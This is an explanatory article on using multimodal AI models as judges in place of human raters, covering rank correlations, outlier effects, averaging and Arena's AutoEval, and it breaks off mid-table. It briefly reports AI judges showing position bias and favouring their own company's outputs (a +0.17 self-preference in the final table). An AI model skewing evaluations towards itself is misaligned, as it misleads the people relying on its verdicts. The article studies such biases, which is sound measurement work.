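# Can a multimodal model's rankings stand in for human rankings? Overall correlation, per-item agreement and what each measure hides

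## What is compared when a model replaces human raters

A multimodal model is an AI model that takes in images, video or audio as well as text. Researchers now often use such models as judges, in place of people, to score, compare or rank things such as pictures from image generators, video clips, photographs of streets or the answers of other AI models. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes the general method. The model receives the material together with a context, usually a written prompt that sets out the criteria, and generates an evaluation, which can be a score, a choice, a label or a sentence.

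The main reason to replace human raters with a model is cost. *PixelBench* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models draw pixel art, pictures built cell by cell on a small grid. Twelve systems, each a model at one setting, completed the same 100 tasks, 75 of them new drawings and 25 edits of existing artwork. Ten people with professional art backgrounds ranked all 1,200 artworks, which took 1,000 ranking lists. Adding a thirteenth system to the ranking with the multimodal judge takes 100 model calls.

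### Scoring one, choosing between two, ordering a list

The judge in *PixelBench* works pointwise: it rates each item alone. It receives the task, the canvas requirement, a reference image and one anonymous artwork, and it returns a whole number from 0 to 100. No rival artwork appears in the call, so the order of the twelve artworks for a task only emerges afterwards, when the researchers sort the scores. (The judge model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, is also one of the twelve competitors. It came first in its own ranking, but it came first in the human one too.)

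*GenArena* (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2026) uses pairwise judging to rank systems that edit images on instruction. The judge model gets the instruction and two edited images and has to choose one. Because models tend to favour an image for its position, Li and colleagues run each comparison twice, with the images swapped, and count a win only when both answers pick the same image. Otherwise they record a tie. When they let the judge declare ties itself, it did so in nearly 40% of the pairs where people had a clear preference.

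A listwise judge gets all the candidates in one message and returns either a full order or just a winner. For a group of eight images, *One Worse Image Flips the Winner* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) needed one message for the listwise pick, compared with 56 to show the judge every pair in both orders.

The same model can give quite different verdicts in different formats. On one set of human-labelled image edits, Li and colleagues found that a small open model, Qwen3-VL 8B, matched the human choice in 58.3% of pairs when it scored the two images separately and in 83.7% when it compared them directly. When Chang and colleagues reordered the images in listwise messages without changing anything else, the top pick changed in 62.5% of 128 groups. They could also switch the winner between two images by adding a third that the model rated below both. So a model's agreement with people under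 one prompt may not carry over to another.

The three formats go back, for multimodal models, to a benchmark from the GPT-4V era. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge*, had models judge text answers about images, such as captions and chart readings, and compared the results with labels by six of the authors. Each format got its own measure:

- for scores, Pearson correlation, which compares the scores themselves and not just their order;
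- for pairs, accuracy;
- for ranked lists, a normalised edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one sequence into the other.

GPT-4V, the best judge Chen and colleagues tested, reached a correlation of 0.490 on scores, an accuracy of 77.3% on pairs (leaving out ties) and 0.361 on lists, where lower is better. They concluded that models were good at pairs and poor at scores and lists. Those three results aren't enough to show that, since random guessing gives a correlation of about 0 but an accuracy of 50%. A second check gives better evidence. Annotators said yes or no to GPT-4V's judgments, and they accepted 79.3% of its pair choices, 69.9% of its scores and 62.1% of its lists. *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) still uses the same three settings, with Pearson correlation for scores.

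### How human judgments become a ranking

The human ranking is also constructed, most simply by averaging. In *PixelBench*, each rater ranks the twelve artworks for a task, and averaging each artwork's ten ranks gives that task's consensus order. Averaging over all 100 tasks then gives each system its place on the human leaderboard. GPT-6 Astra leads with a mean rank of 3.34, so at least some raters often ranked another artwork above the clear favourite's. Other datasets average ratings rather than ranks. Chang and colleagues, for instance, used a public collection in which every image has a mean human rating on a five-point scale.

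Complete rankings become impractical once there are dozens of systems. Public leaderboards collect votes on pairs instead: a visitor sees two outputs without the systems' names and picks the better one. The best known is Arena, and Arena's *FAQ* explains that it turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952. The method gives every system $i$ a positive strength $\pi_i$ and assumes, in the form that *Language Model Council* (2024) sets out, that

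$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \pi_j}.$$

The fitting procedure finds the strengths that make the observed votes most probable. Suppose generator A beats generator B in 75 of 100 votes, and B beats generator C in 60 of 90. These results are most probable if A is three times as strong as B and B is twice as strong as C. If C's strength is set to 1, B's is 2 and A's is 6. The model then predicts that A would beat C in 6 of every 7 votes, about 86%, although nobody has compared the two. A leaderboard can therefore rank generators without comparing every pair.

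Published ratings usually put the strengths on the scale familiar from chess, which Li and colleagues also use:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_j - R_i)/400}}.$$

Only the differences between ratings matter. If C is rated 1,000, B is rated about 1,120 and A about 1,311. On the art leaderboard that Arena (2026) published on 29 November, the first system had 1,422 points and the second 1,418. By the formula, voters would prefer the first system in 50.6% of direct comparisons with the second, and in 72% of those with the fifteenth, which had 1,258 points. A list of ranks hides these differences because neighbouring systems are always one rank apart.

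The model also gives each system a single score, so it cannot show that A draws better faces and B better logos unless someone fits it separately to the votes on faces and the votes on logos.

### Item, category, system

A judge's verdicts can be compared with human verdicts at several levels, and *PixelBench* reports figures for all of them.

Per-item agreement measures whether the judge and people agree about a particular artwork or pair of artworks. For example, one task asks for a seaside in summer, and its twelve artworks form 66 pairs. For each pair, one can check whether the judge and the raters' consensus rank the same artwork higher. Hong and colleagues summarise this with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs ordered the same way minus the share ordered the opposite way. They compute it for each task and then average across tasks, which gives 0.557. Ignoring ties, the two orders agree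 on about 78% of pairs, so about 15 of the 66 pairs are reversed in a typical task.

The same measure can be averaged within a category, which is a group of items of one kind. It is 0.609 for tasks with characters and 0.460 for materials, such as repeating texture tiles. Systems can also be ranked within each category, where the human order may differ from the overall one. Arena sorts its text-to-image prompts into seven categories, and on its leaderboard of 28 January 2026, Qwen-Image-2512 ranked 13th overall but 6th for portraits. A judge that reproduced the overall human order perfectly would still mislead someone choosing a portrait generator.

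Correlations for individual categories can be hard to interpret, because the human rankings aren't always split into the same categories as the judge's. Li and colleagues report correlations of 0.87 for basic edits, 0.80 for edits that need reasoning and 0.50 for compositions from several source images, but they compare all three of the judge's rankings with a single general ranking from Arena. The 0.50 may therefore come from bad judging, or from a real difference between composing images and the simpler requests that Arena's visitors make. Li and colleagues favour the second explanation, but this comparison can't show which is correct.

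A system-level comparison averages each generator's results into one score, then compares how the model and the human raters rank the generators. In *PixelBench*, the model judge's leaderboard and the human one have a Spearman's rho of 0.958, on a scale from -1 to 1. The judge ranks Claude Opus 5 second and the raters rank Gemini 3.8 Flash second, but no system's position differs by more than two places. Each observation in such a correlation is a system rather than an individual item. *What Comes Next?* (2026), a benchmark for story continuation in several media, states that its correlation is computed over 32 system configurations, not individual scores. The 0.958 in *PixelBench* is likewise computed from twelve points, although these summarize results for 1,200 artworks.

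The 0.557 and the 0.958 come from the same judge and the same artworks. The difference in coefficients explains part of the gap, since Kendall's tau is usually lower than Spearman's rho on the same data, but most of the gap has other causes.

### When the items themselves are ranked

Some uses rank images themselves instead of systems. For Place Pulse 2.0, volunteers compared street photographs from 56 cities by answering questions such as "which place looks safer?" *UrbanAlign* (2026) reports that the dataset contains 1,169,078 comparisons of 110,688 images on six qualities, including safe, beautiful, depressing and boring. The aim is to rank the places, and a ranking of faces by a perceived trait has the same structure.

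The meaning of "overall correlation" depends on what each point represents. In *PixelBench* each point is an average over 100 artworks, while in a ranking of streets it is a single photograph with few human votes behind it. Photographs in Place Pulse 2.0 appeared about 21 times each on average, or three to four times for each quality. Arena's November leaderboard, with 953,510 votes and 88 systems, averages more than 21,000 appearances per system. Repeated votes on the same pair of streets are even rarer. *UrbanAlign* started from 360,095 pairs judged for safety and kept only the 1,412 that had at least two votes and a majority for one answer.

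For multimodal models on this kind of task, *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) cites agreement of R² = 0.40–0.45 in two study areas. If that is a squared correlation, the correlation is roughly 0.63 to 0.67. The higher figure of 0.958 from *PixelBench* doesn't show that models judge pixel art better than streets, because it benefits from averaging a hundred works by each maker and the street figure has no such averaging. A planner who averaged the scores of each district's photographs before ranking the districts would be making a comparison more like the one in *PixelBench*, and would probably see a higher correlation.

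Pooling all the items isn't always possible. The raters in *PixelBench* ranked artworks only within a task, so their data don't record whether the best seaside is better than the best icon. The judge's 0-to-100 scores can be used to compare artworks across tasks, but there are no human rankings to check those comparisons against.

### From correlation to replacement

Researchers validate a judge so they can use it where they have no human ratings. Hong and colleagues use the judge's leaderboard as the main table of their paper and the human leaderboard to calibrate it. They also use the judge for comparisons that no human rated. For example, the judge's score for GPT-6 Astra on the editing tasks fell from 88.0 to 77.8 when they stopped the model from viewing its own drawings. To support this use of the judge, they report the correlation between the two leaderboards and compare the judge with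 individual raters.

Li and colleagues argue that a judge model can replace human raters because its ranking correlates with theirs. Across seven editing systems, their pairwise rankings correlate with Arena's human rankings at 0.86, and they present the method as an automated standard for the field. The judge behind that figure, Qwen3-VL 8B, picked the same image as people in 63.6% of pairs on a separate test. The larger model they chose for their final leaderboard did so in 68.0%.

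## Overall rank correlation and what it leaves out

Researchers usually use one coefficient to summarize how closely a judge's ranking of systems matches the human ranking. Hong and colleagues report 0.958 for twelve pixel-art systems, and Li and colleagues report 0.86 for seven image editors. How much these figures prove depends partly on which coefficient is used, but more on which systems are compared.

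### Pearson, Spearman and Kendall

Suppose people and a judge have each scored six image generators out of 100:

| Generator | Human score | Judge's score | Human rank | Judge's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 74 | 71 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 73 | 73 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 72 | 70 | 3 | 5 |
| D | 71 | 74 | 4 | 1 |
| E | 70 | 72 | 5 | 3 |
| F | 20 | 15 | 6 | 6 |

Pearson's r compares the scores themselves. If $x_i$ is the human score of system $i$, $y_i$ is the judge's score, and $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are the two means, then

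$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2 \, \sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}}.$$

Pearson's correlation equals 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising straight line and -1 when they lie on a falling one. A system whose human and model scores are both far from their means adds a large product to the numerator, so it affects the result much more than the other systems.

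Spearman's rho is Pearson's r computed on the ranks. When there are no ties, it simplifies to

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between a system's two ranks and $n$ is the number of systems. Leaving out F for the moment, the differences are 3, 0, 2, 3 and 2 places. Their squares add up to 26, so rho is 1 - 156/120, or -0.30.

Kendall's tau counts pairs. With $C$ pairs in the same order and $D$ pairs in the opposite order,

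$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

Generators A to E form ten pairs. The judge's ranking matches the human ranking on four of them (A over C, B over C, B over E and D over E) and differs on six, so tau is -0.20. Tau is easier to interpret than rho. Without ties, a tau of 0.60 means that the two rankings agree on 80% of pairs. Rho squares the differences in rank, so one system that is six places off lowers it more than six systems that are each one place off.

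Judges that give whole-number scores often produce ties, and tau can't then reach 1 even if the judge never contradicts people. A variant called tau-b adjusts for this. If $n_0$ is the number of pairs, $n_1$ the number tied in the human scores and $n_2$ the number tied in the judge's, then

$$\tau_b = \frac{C - D}{\sqrt{(n_0 - n_1)(n_0 - n_2)}}.$$

Suppose people rank five systems without ties, and a judge gives those systems, from best to worst, 5, 4, 4, 3 and 3 stars. The judge's scores match the human order on eight of the ten pairs and tie on the other two. Plain tau is 0.80 and tau-b is 0.89.

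*AVENUE* (2026), a benchmark for models that edit video and sound together, uses tau-b to check its judge, Qwen3-Omni, against 13 annotators. The judge scores 0.353, compared with 0.546 between annotators. On simple pairwise agreement, the judge reaches 67.0%, compared with 71.1% between annotators. The judge looks nearly as good as a person on pairwise agreement but clearly worse on tau-b, so a reader needs the human figure on the same measure to tell whether either score is good.

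### One very bad system

Among generators A to E, the judge does slightly worse than a random order would on average, with Pearson's r and Spearman's rho both at -0.30. Both the judge and people score generator F far below the rest. Adding it raises Pearson's r to 0.99, Spearman's rho to 0.26 and Kendall's tau to 0.20, although the judge orders the other five no better than before. F alone contributes 2,058 of the 2,467 in the numerator of Pearson's r. The rank measures rise less because F can only be one place below the next system, however bad it is. They still rise because F adds five pairs that are easy to order correctly.

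Machine translation researchers met this problem before multimodal judges existed. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) has compared automatic quality metrics with human ratings every year since 2007. Its organisers first used Spearman's rho, but rho heavily penalises a metric for swapping systems with nearly equal scores, of which there are many. In 2014 they switched to Pearson's r, which is much more sensitive to outliers.

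Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, reanalysed the 2019 results to see how much the outliers mattered. The most striking case is YiSi-2, a metric that compares a translation directly with the source text. Its correlation with human scores was 0.92 over 22 English–German systems, but -0.01 without the two systems that were far worse than the others. The outliers also hid differences between metrics. Without them, the correlation for BLEU, which counts the word sequences that a translation shares with a human one, fell from 0.97 to 0.81, while the correlation for the neural metric ESIM only fell from 0.99 to 0.93.

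An outlier can also make a metric look worse than it is on the other systems. YiSi-2 gave a very high score to one poor English–Russian system, and its correlation for that language pair was -0.77 including that system and 0.13 excluding it.

Mathur and colleagues proposed a rule for finding outliers. It measures each system's distance from the median human score $m$ and divides it by a typical distance:

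$$z_i = \frac{s_i - m}{1.483 \times \text{median}_j\,|s_j - m|}.$$

Here $s_i$ is the human score of system $i$, and the rule drops any system whose $z$ is above 2.5 or below -2.5. In the example with six generators, F has a $z$ of about -23 and the others are all within 1.2 of zero, so the rule drops only F. The rule relies on the median because F would distort an ordinary mean and standard deviation.

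The rule uses only the human scores so that it doesn't discard a judge's errors. If a judge ranks a mediocre system first, that system will look odd on a plot of both scores, but it should stay in because it's evidence of such an error. Removing outliers can still hide errors of this kind. Most metrics overrated the outlier in Gujarati–English, and removing it raised BLEU's correlation from 0.83 to 0.97. Mathur and colleagues therefore advised evaluators to report the correlation both with and without outliers and to plot the scores.

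Benchmarks for image or video models can have the same problem if they include one or two weak older systems for reference. Those systems are obviously worse, so ranking them below the others raises a judge's overall correlation with human rankings.

### What a few systems can prove

Nine systems form 36 pairs. A judge that orders 34 of them as people do has a tau of 0.889, and one that orders 30 as people do has a tau of 0.667. A difference of four pairs is enough to separate a judge that looks excellent from one that looks fairly good. If the systems in those four pairs are nearly equal, another batch of images could easily reverse their order.

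Five systems can be ordered in 120 ways, so a judge that ordered them at random would match the human ranking exactly once in 120 tries on average. It would reach a rho of at least 0.9 once in 24 tries, because swapping two neighbours in the perfect order still gives 0.9 and there are four such swaps. A researcher who tried 24 uninformative prompts on the same five systems could therefore expect about one result that good, if the results were independent.

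Most judges are much better than random, so it's more useful to estimate the range of true correlations consistent with the observed one. A standard approximation, Fisher's transformation, gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.30 to 0.98 for a correlation of 0.86 over seven systems. For 0.958 over twelve systems, the interval is about 0.85 to 0.99. The approximation is crude for ranks and for so few points, but I don't expect a better method to make the first interval narrow.

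Another way to get an interval is the bootstrap, which recomputes the correlation many times on random redraws of the data. *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics using Resampling Methods* (2021) sets out three versions, which differ in what they redraw. Applied to the pixel-art comparison, they would work as follows:

- Resampling items keeps the twelve systems and draws 100 tasks from the 100 with replacement, so that some tasks appear twice and others not at all. Each redraw gives two new leaderboards and a new correlation, and the middle 95% of these correlations form the interval. It covers the uncertainty from the choice of tasks, for these twelve systems only.
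- Resampling systems keeps the tasks and draws twelve systems with replacement. The interval then covers other systems of the same kind on the same tasks.
- Resampling both allows for new systems and new tasks at once, and usually gives the widest interval.

If a judge will score new systems, a confidence interval computed by resampling only the items is too narrow, because it leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of tested systems.

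Scoring more items doesn't solve this. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (2022) compared confidence intervals based only on the texts that people had rated with intervals for which the metrics scored the whole test set. On two datasets, using the whole test set narrowed the intervals by 14% and 12% when both systems and texts were resampled, but by only 1% and 6% when only systems were resampled. Having a judge score thousands of extra images will make its averages more stable, but there will still be only twelve systems. Even resampling systems can't show how a judge will handle a new generator unlike the earlier ones.

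### The right order at the wrong level

If a judge's scores are all two points higher than the human scores, rho, tau and Pearson's r are all 1. Pearson's r is also 1 if the judge's scores are all half the human scores, and the two rank measures stay at 1 under any change that preserves the order. These differences are harmless if someone only wants a ranking, but they matter when a score has to clear a pass mark or when someone compares scores from two judges.

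Shifts like this are common. In *Judge Model for Large-scale Multimodality Benchmarks* (2026), a judge model ranked Gemini 2.5, Phi-4 and Qwen 2.5 in the same order as three annotators did in each of four modalities, but typically scored them 0.1 to 0.3 points lower. The paper attributes the lower scores to the judge being stricter about answers with faulty justifications. With three models, a random order would match the annotators' order one time in six, and the four modalities aren't independent tests if the same model tends to be best in all of them.

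Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, found the same pattern between AI judges. Their benchmark tests models on what an image or video implies, and a judge marks the answers against written criteria. Three judges from different companies ranked five models in the same order, but GPT-5.6 Terra scored them 2.4 points lower on average than the other two did. The perfect rank correlation also depended on a small gap in GPT-5.6 Terra's marks, where Claude Fable 5 scored 30.2% and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.0%, a difference of about one task.

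The largest shift appears in *Beauty is in the AI of the beholder*, a preprint on faces by Grandas, Cely-Acosta and colleagues (2026). Dolan (2026) reported on it for the psychology news site PsyPost in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini overrate facial attractiveness compared to human judges*. The study used 102 photographs that 2,513 people had already rated from 1, "much less attractive than average", to 7, "much more attractive than average". Four models rated the faces one at a time, and the researchers averaged repeated runs until the ratings were stable. Grok needed 41 runs, while the others needed six to nine.

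GPT, Claude and Gemini ordered the faces much as people did, with a rho of 0.74 to 0.76 against the average human rating. Grok's rho was 0.58, with an interval of 0.43 to 0.70. A typical rater's correlation with the average of the other raters was 0.59, so the first three models tracked the average better than most individual raters did.

The models rated the faces higher than people did. Their averages ranged from 4.41 (GPT) to 5.21 (Grok), while the human average was 3.02. Grandas and colleagues also computed an intraclass correlation, which counts a difference in average scores as disagreement. It was 0.08 to 0.19 between the models and individual raters, compared with 0.27 between one rater and another. An app built on one of these models could rank its users' photographs fairly well and still score most of them higher than people would.

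Subtracting a constant wouldn't fully correct the ratings, because the models used a narrower range than people did and the shift differed between men's and women's faces. People rated men's faces 0.65 points below women's, while the models rated them only about 0.1 to 0.2 points below. The dataset also doesn't record the exact question that the human raters saw, so the researchers adapted one from an earlier study, and a different wording might have changed the overall level of the models' scores. The study comes from Qoves, a company that sells beauty advice.

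The statisticians Martin Bland and Douglas Altman devised a simple way to measure level and scatter separately. For every item, subtract the human score from the judge's. The mean of these differences, $\bar{d}$, shows how far the judge is too high or too low on average. With $s_d$ as their standard deviation, the limits of agreement are

$$\bar{d} \pm 1.96\, s_d.$$

If the differences are roughly normally distributed, about 95% of them fall between the limits. For the judge that always adds two points, the mean difference and both limits are 2, so subtracting two points would correct its scores completely.

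For generators A to E, the mean difference is 0 and the limits are -5.0 and 5.0. Adding F changes the mean to -0.8 and the limits to -6.8 and 5.2. This slightly widens the limits, even though it raises Pearson's r from -0.30 to 0.99. The judge can't order A to E because its scores can differ from the human scores by about five points in either direction, and the human scores for these generators all lie within four points of each other.

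Ning, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *MC-SEARCH*, report both kinds of figure for a multimodal judge. Their benchmark tests models that answer questions by searching for texts and images over several steps. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the answers, and computer scientists with or working towards doctorates graded a random sample of 100:

| Quality | Pearson's r | Spearman's rho | Mean difference | Limits of agreement |
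|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.96 | 0.96 | +0.08 | 0.66 |
| Entity coverage | 0.94 | 0.87 | +0.12 | 0.93 |
| Coherence | 0.61 | 0.82 | -0.02 | 0.68 |
| Alignment of steps | 0.93 | 0.79 | +0.28 | 1.00 |
| Combined score | 0.93 | 0.87 | +0.11 | 0.86 |

Ning and colleagues give the limits as a single number, presumably the distance on either side of the mean difference. They don't state whether the judge or the experts scored higher when the difference is positive.

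The judge does far worse on coherence than on any other quality by Pearson's r, yet its limits of agreement there are nearly the narrowest and its mean difference is the smallest. This is probably because the answers differed little in coherence. If the judge's scores and the experts' were about equally spread out, these figures imply that accuracy scores varied roughly three times as much as coherence scores. In that case, the judge's errors were similar in size on both qualities but larger relative to the real variation in coherence, which would lower Pearson's r. Alignment has a high Pearson's r but the largest mean difference and the widest limits. Someone who needs usable scores would trust the judge more on coherence than on alignment, although the correlations alone would suggest the opposite.

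### The first few places

Most people who consult a leaderboard want to know which system is best, or which two or three are worth trying. The order of the top few systems has very little effect on an overall coefficient. If a judge reversed the top three of twelve systems and ordered the other nine perfectly, its rho would be 0.972, higher than the pixel-art judge's 0.958. On a leaderboard with 88 systems, like Arena's in November, a judge could reverse the entire top ten and still have a rho of 0.997.

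The leading systems are also often close together, like the top two on Arena's art leaderboard. Guo and colleagues report intervals from resampling their 522 tasks. GPT-6 Astra leads with 53.6%, plus or minus 4.1 points, and the next four models score between 46.6% and 40.8%, each plus or minus nearly four points. The intervals of those four all overlap, so a judge that swapped two neighbours among them might not be wrong, although comparing two models task by task could separate them better than the intervals suggest.

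*Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) offers some direct evidence that multimodal models have more trouble with small gaps. It tested them in place of the human participants in four studies of explainable AI, which develops ways to explain a model's output to people. Across 26 comparisons between conditions, the models reproduced the human order more consistently when the human difference was larger (rho = 0.54). Some of the smaller human differences may be due to chance, so the models' failures there are hard to interpret.

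Mathur and colleagues concluded that there were too few systems to tell whether translation metrics are worse at judging good translations. In 2019, the WMT organisers had recomputed the correlations between metrics and human judgments for fewer and fewer of the best systems. The correlations fell for seven of 18 language pairs, and with only four systems left they were near zero or negative. Mathur and colleagues then computed the correlation for every four adjacent systems in the ranking. For German–English, BLEU agreed perfectly with people on the systems ranked second to fifth, but its correlation was -1 on those ranked first to fourth. They concluded that closeness in quality could explain low correlations anywhere in the ranking.

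They then looked at how BLEU and people judged 1,362 pairs of systems. People found no significant difference in more than half of the pairs where BLEU showed a statistically significant difference of up to three points. When the BLEU difference was three to five points, people found no significant difference in about a quarter of the pairs. Published papers typically claimed improvements of one or two points.

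Researchers could find the same kind of threshold for a multimodal judge by checking how large a gap in its scores has to be before people reliably prefer the higher-scoring system. For leading systems whose scores are closer than that, they would need to ask people to compare the outputs directly.

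## How averaging turns weak item agreement into a strong ranking

In a typical pixel-art task, the *PixelBench* judge puts about 15 of the 66 pairs of systems in the opposite order to people, yet its leaderboard of all twelve systems nearly matches theirs. This is mostly because averaging across tasks partly cancels out the judge's mistakes, while a better system's advantage adds up.

### Why random errors cancel

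Suppose two image generators, A and B, answer the same prompts, and A is better overall. On each prompt the judge picks A's image with probability $p$, independently of its other choices. The probability that A wins more than half of $n$ prompts is

$$P = \sum_{k > n/2} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}.$$

If $p$ is 0.6, A wins the majority of 100 prompts 97.3% of the time. The generators tie 1.0% of the time, and B wins the other 1.7%. With only 25 prompts, A wins about 85% of the time. For larger numbers a normal approximation is easier to use:

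$$P \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{(p - \tfrac12)\sqrt{n}}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$. The formula multiplies the judge's lead over a coin flip, $p - \tfrac12$, by the square root of the number of prompts, so a judge with half the lead needs about four times as many prompts. At $p = 0.52$ it takes about 2,600 prompts to be as reliable as a judge with $p = 0.6$ is on 100.

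This $p$ isn't the judge's per-item agreement with people, because people don't prefer A every time either. Suppose they prefer A on a share $h$ of prompts, and the judge matches their choice with probability $a$, whichever image they chose. Then

$$p = ha + (1-h)(1-a) = \frac12 + \frac{(2h-1)(2a-1)}{2}.$$

If people prefer A on 75% of prompts and the judge agrees with them 70% of the time, the judge prefers A on 60% of prompts ($p = 0.60$). As long as the agreement rate $a$ is above one half, the judge favours the same generator as people do, so it will order the two correctly given enough prompts. But it will understate the gap. Here, a human lead of 75 to 25 shrinks to 60 to 40, or from 191 points to 70 on the Elo scale.

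Closely matched systems are much harder to rank. If people prefer A on just 52% of prompts, the same judge picks A 50.8% of the time and would need about 16,000 prompts to be as reliable as it was with 100.

Averaged scores behave the same way. Suppose A's image is five points better than B's on every prompt, and the judge's score for each image has a random error with a standard deviation of 15 points. The judge orders a single pair correctly 59% of the time. If it averages its scores over 100 prompts before comparing the generators, it orders them correctly 99% of the time.

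All of this assumes that the errors are independent, and they often won't be. A judge that misreads lettering will probably do so on every prompt that asks for a poster. If the errors on any two prompts have a correlation of $r$, then $n$ prompts are worth only

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

independent ones. With $r = 0.05$, 100 prompts are worth about 17, and the 97% falls to roughly 80%. Even a million prompts would be worth no more than 20.

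### Errors that favour one system

More prompts don't remove an error that favours one system. Let $b$ be the amount by which such an error raises or lowers A's chance of winning each prompt:

$$p = \frac12 + \frac{(2h-1)(2a-1)}{2} + b.$$

The random spread of A's share of wins, $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, shrinks as $n$ grows, but the bias $b$ stays the same. Suppose people prefer A on 60% of prompts and an unbiased judge would match them 80% of the time. That judge would pick A with probability 0.56, and a bias of ten percentage points towards B lowers this to 0.46. The chance that A wins the majority is then about 34% with 25 prompts, 18% with 100 and 0.5% with 1,000, so adding prompts makes the judge more likely to rank the two models incorrectly.

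A bias that applies equally to every system does not change the ranking, because only the difference between two systems' biases affects their order.

The agreement rate reveals little about this, as an example with three imaginary judges shows. In the example, people prefer A on 60 of 100 prompts and B on the other 40.

| | A's wins given to B | B's wins given to A | Judge's result, A to B | Agreement with people |
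|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 12 | 8 | 56 to 44 | 80% |
| Judge 2 | 20 | 0 | 40 to 60 | 80% |
| Judge 3 | 24 (expected) | 24 (expected) | 60 to 40 | 52% (expected) |

Judge 1 gets one in five of A's wins wrong and one in five of B's. Most of these errors cancel out, so A still leads, but by less. Judge 2 makes the same number of errors, but all of them favor B, so B ranks above A.

Judge 3 also gives A 60 wins, but on prompts unrelated to the ones where people preferred A. By chance, it would agree with people on about 36 of its 60 choices of A and about 16 of its 40 choices of B, or 52% of prompts. Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, would therefore be about 0. Judge 3 still matches the human ranking and margin exactly, so it would pass any comparison of rankings despite being useless for choosing the better image for a particular prompt.

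A researcher with human labels can tell the three apart by counting the errors against each system separately. Papers that report only an agreement rate or a correlation rarely include that count.

A judge that gives scores can also reverse a ranking even when it treats every system the same way. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) proves that consistent judge behaviour is enough to recover the true ranking when there are two possible scores, but not when there are three or more. In an invented example, people give every image from generator X a 2 out of 3, while 55% of generator Y's images get a 1 and 45% get a 3. X is ahead on average, 2.0 to 1.9. A judge that scores the 1s and 3s correctly but marks 60% of the 2s down to 1, whichever generator they come from, ranks Y first, 1.9 to 1.4. With only two scores, a judge that is better than chance and equally error-prone for every system always gives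 more good marks to the generator with more good images.

### Arena's AutoEval

The best evidence that a model can replace human votes on a leaderboard comes from Arena, the largest collector of such votes. On 30 July 2026 Arena introduced AutoEval, which gives a new model a provisional score within an hour of its release instead of days later. Arena labels these scores and updates them once enough people have voted.

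A reward model casts the votes. This is a model that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number, and Arena trained it on millions of its own visitors' pairwise choices so that the response people preferred tends to get the higher number. To rate a new model, AutoEval goes through four steps:

1. It samples real prompts, with the responses that existing models gave, from Arena's live traffic.
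2. The new model answers the same prompts.
3. The reward model scores both responses to each prompt. A softmax turns the two scores into a split vote: if $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the scores, A gets $1/(1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)})$ of the vote. A lead of one point gives A 73% of it.
4. Arena adds these votes to the human votes on all the other models and computes the ratings in the usual way.

Unlike a plain win or loss, a split vote gives a narrow preference less weight than a clear one, so an error on a near tie has little effect on the ranking. The human votes also fix the positions of the other models, so the reward model only has to place the new model among them.

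Arena tested the method by training a reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and using it to score every model released afterwards. The rank correlation between these AutoEval scores and the scores from live votes was above 0.98, and most AutoEval scores fell well within the confidence intervals of the live ones. Scoring later models is a much harder test of a judge than scoring the models its developers used to tune it.

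A high correlation could come from a wide spread in model quality, so Arena's results by size of gap are more informative. In head-to-head comparisons among more than 40 test models, AutoEval picked the better model over 90% of the time when the true gap was more than 10 rating points, and every time when it was more than 15. If the 90% figure includes gaps above 15 points, all the errors come from gaps of 10 to 15 points, so accuracy in that range must be somewhat lower. When two models are within 5 points of each other, the live votes can't separate them either.

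A gap of 10 points means people prefer the better model in only 51.4% of direct comparisons. It would take about 4,600 direct votes to distinguish that from an even split with 95% confidence. No judge could notice such a gap on single prompts, so AutoEval's success at this level depends entirely on averaging and on very little bias between models.

Arena doesn't report how often the reward model agrees with a single human vote. It says its text model predicts preferences 8–10% more accurately than general-purpose judges such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but doesn't give the accuracy of any of them. For images, it trained a separate reward model on more than 3 million pairs of pictures. That model beat the next-best reward model of its type by over nine points on MMRB2, a public benchmark from Meta, but Arena again gives no absolute score. Arena presents the 0.98 before it discusses media other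 than text and gives no equivalent for its image leaderboard, so the evidence for replacing human voters on images is weaker than a reader might assume from the 0.98.

AutoEval also differs from an ordinary prompted multimodal model because it was trained on data from the population whose votes it predicts. This training removes much of the systematic difference between a general-purpose judge and those voters. The result supports using a specially trained judge on Arena's own prompts, but it gives little reason to expect a general-purpose model to do as well on prompts from elsewhere.

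### Five judges on 4,000 battles

Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, tested general-purpose judges on Arena's votes and got much weaker results. They used 4,000 text battles from 2025, each consisting of one request, two anonymous responses and one visitor's choice between them. The battles covered nine systems in 33 pairings, about 120 per pairing. Five models from three companies judged each battle twice, with the order of the responses reversed the second time. If a judge's two choices differed, Han and Kim counted a tie. They fixed their hypotheses, prompt and analysis code before collecting the main results.

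| Judge | Cohen's kappa with votes | Kendall's tau with human ranking | Pairings where it didn't settle on the human order | Extra preference for its own company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 8 of 23 | +0.17 |
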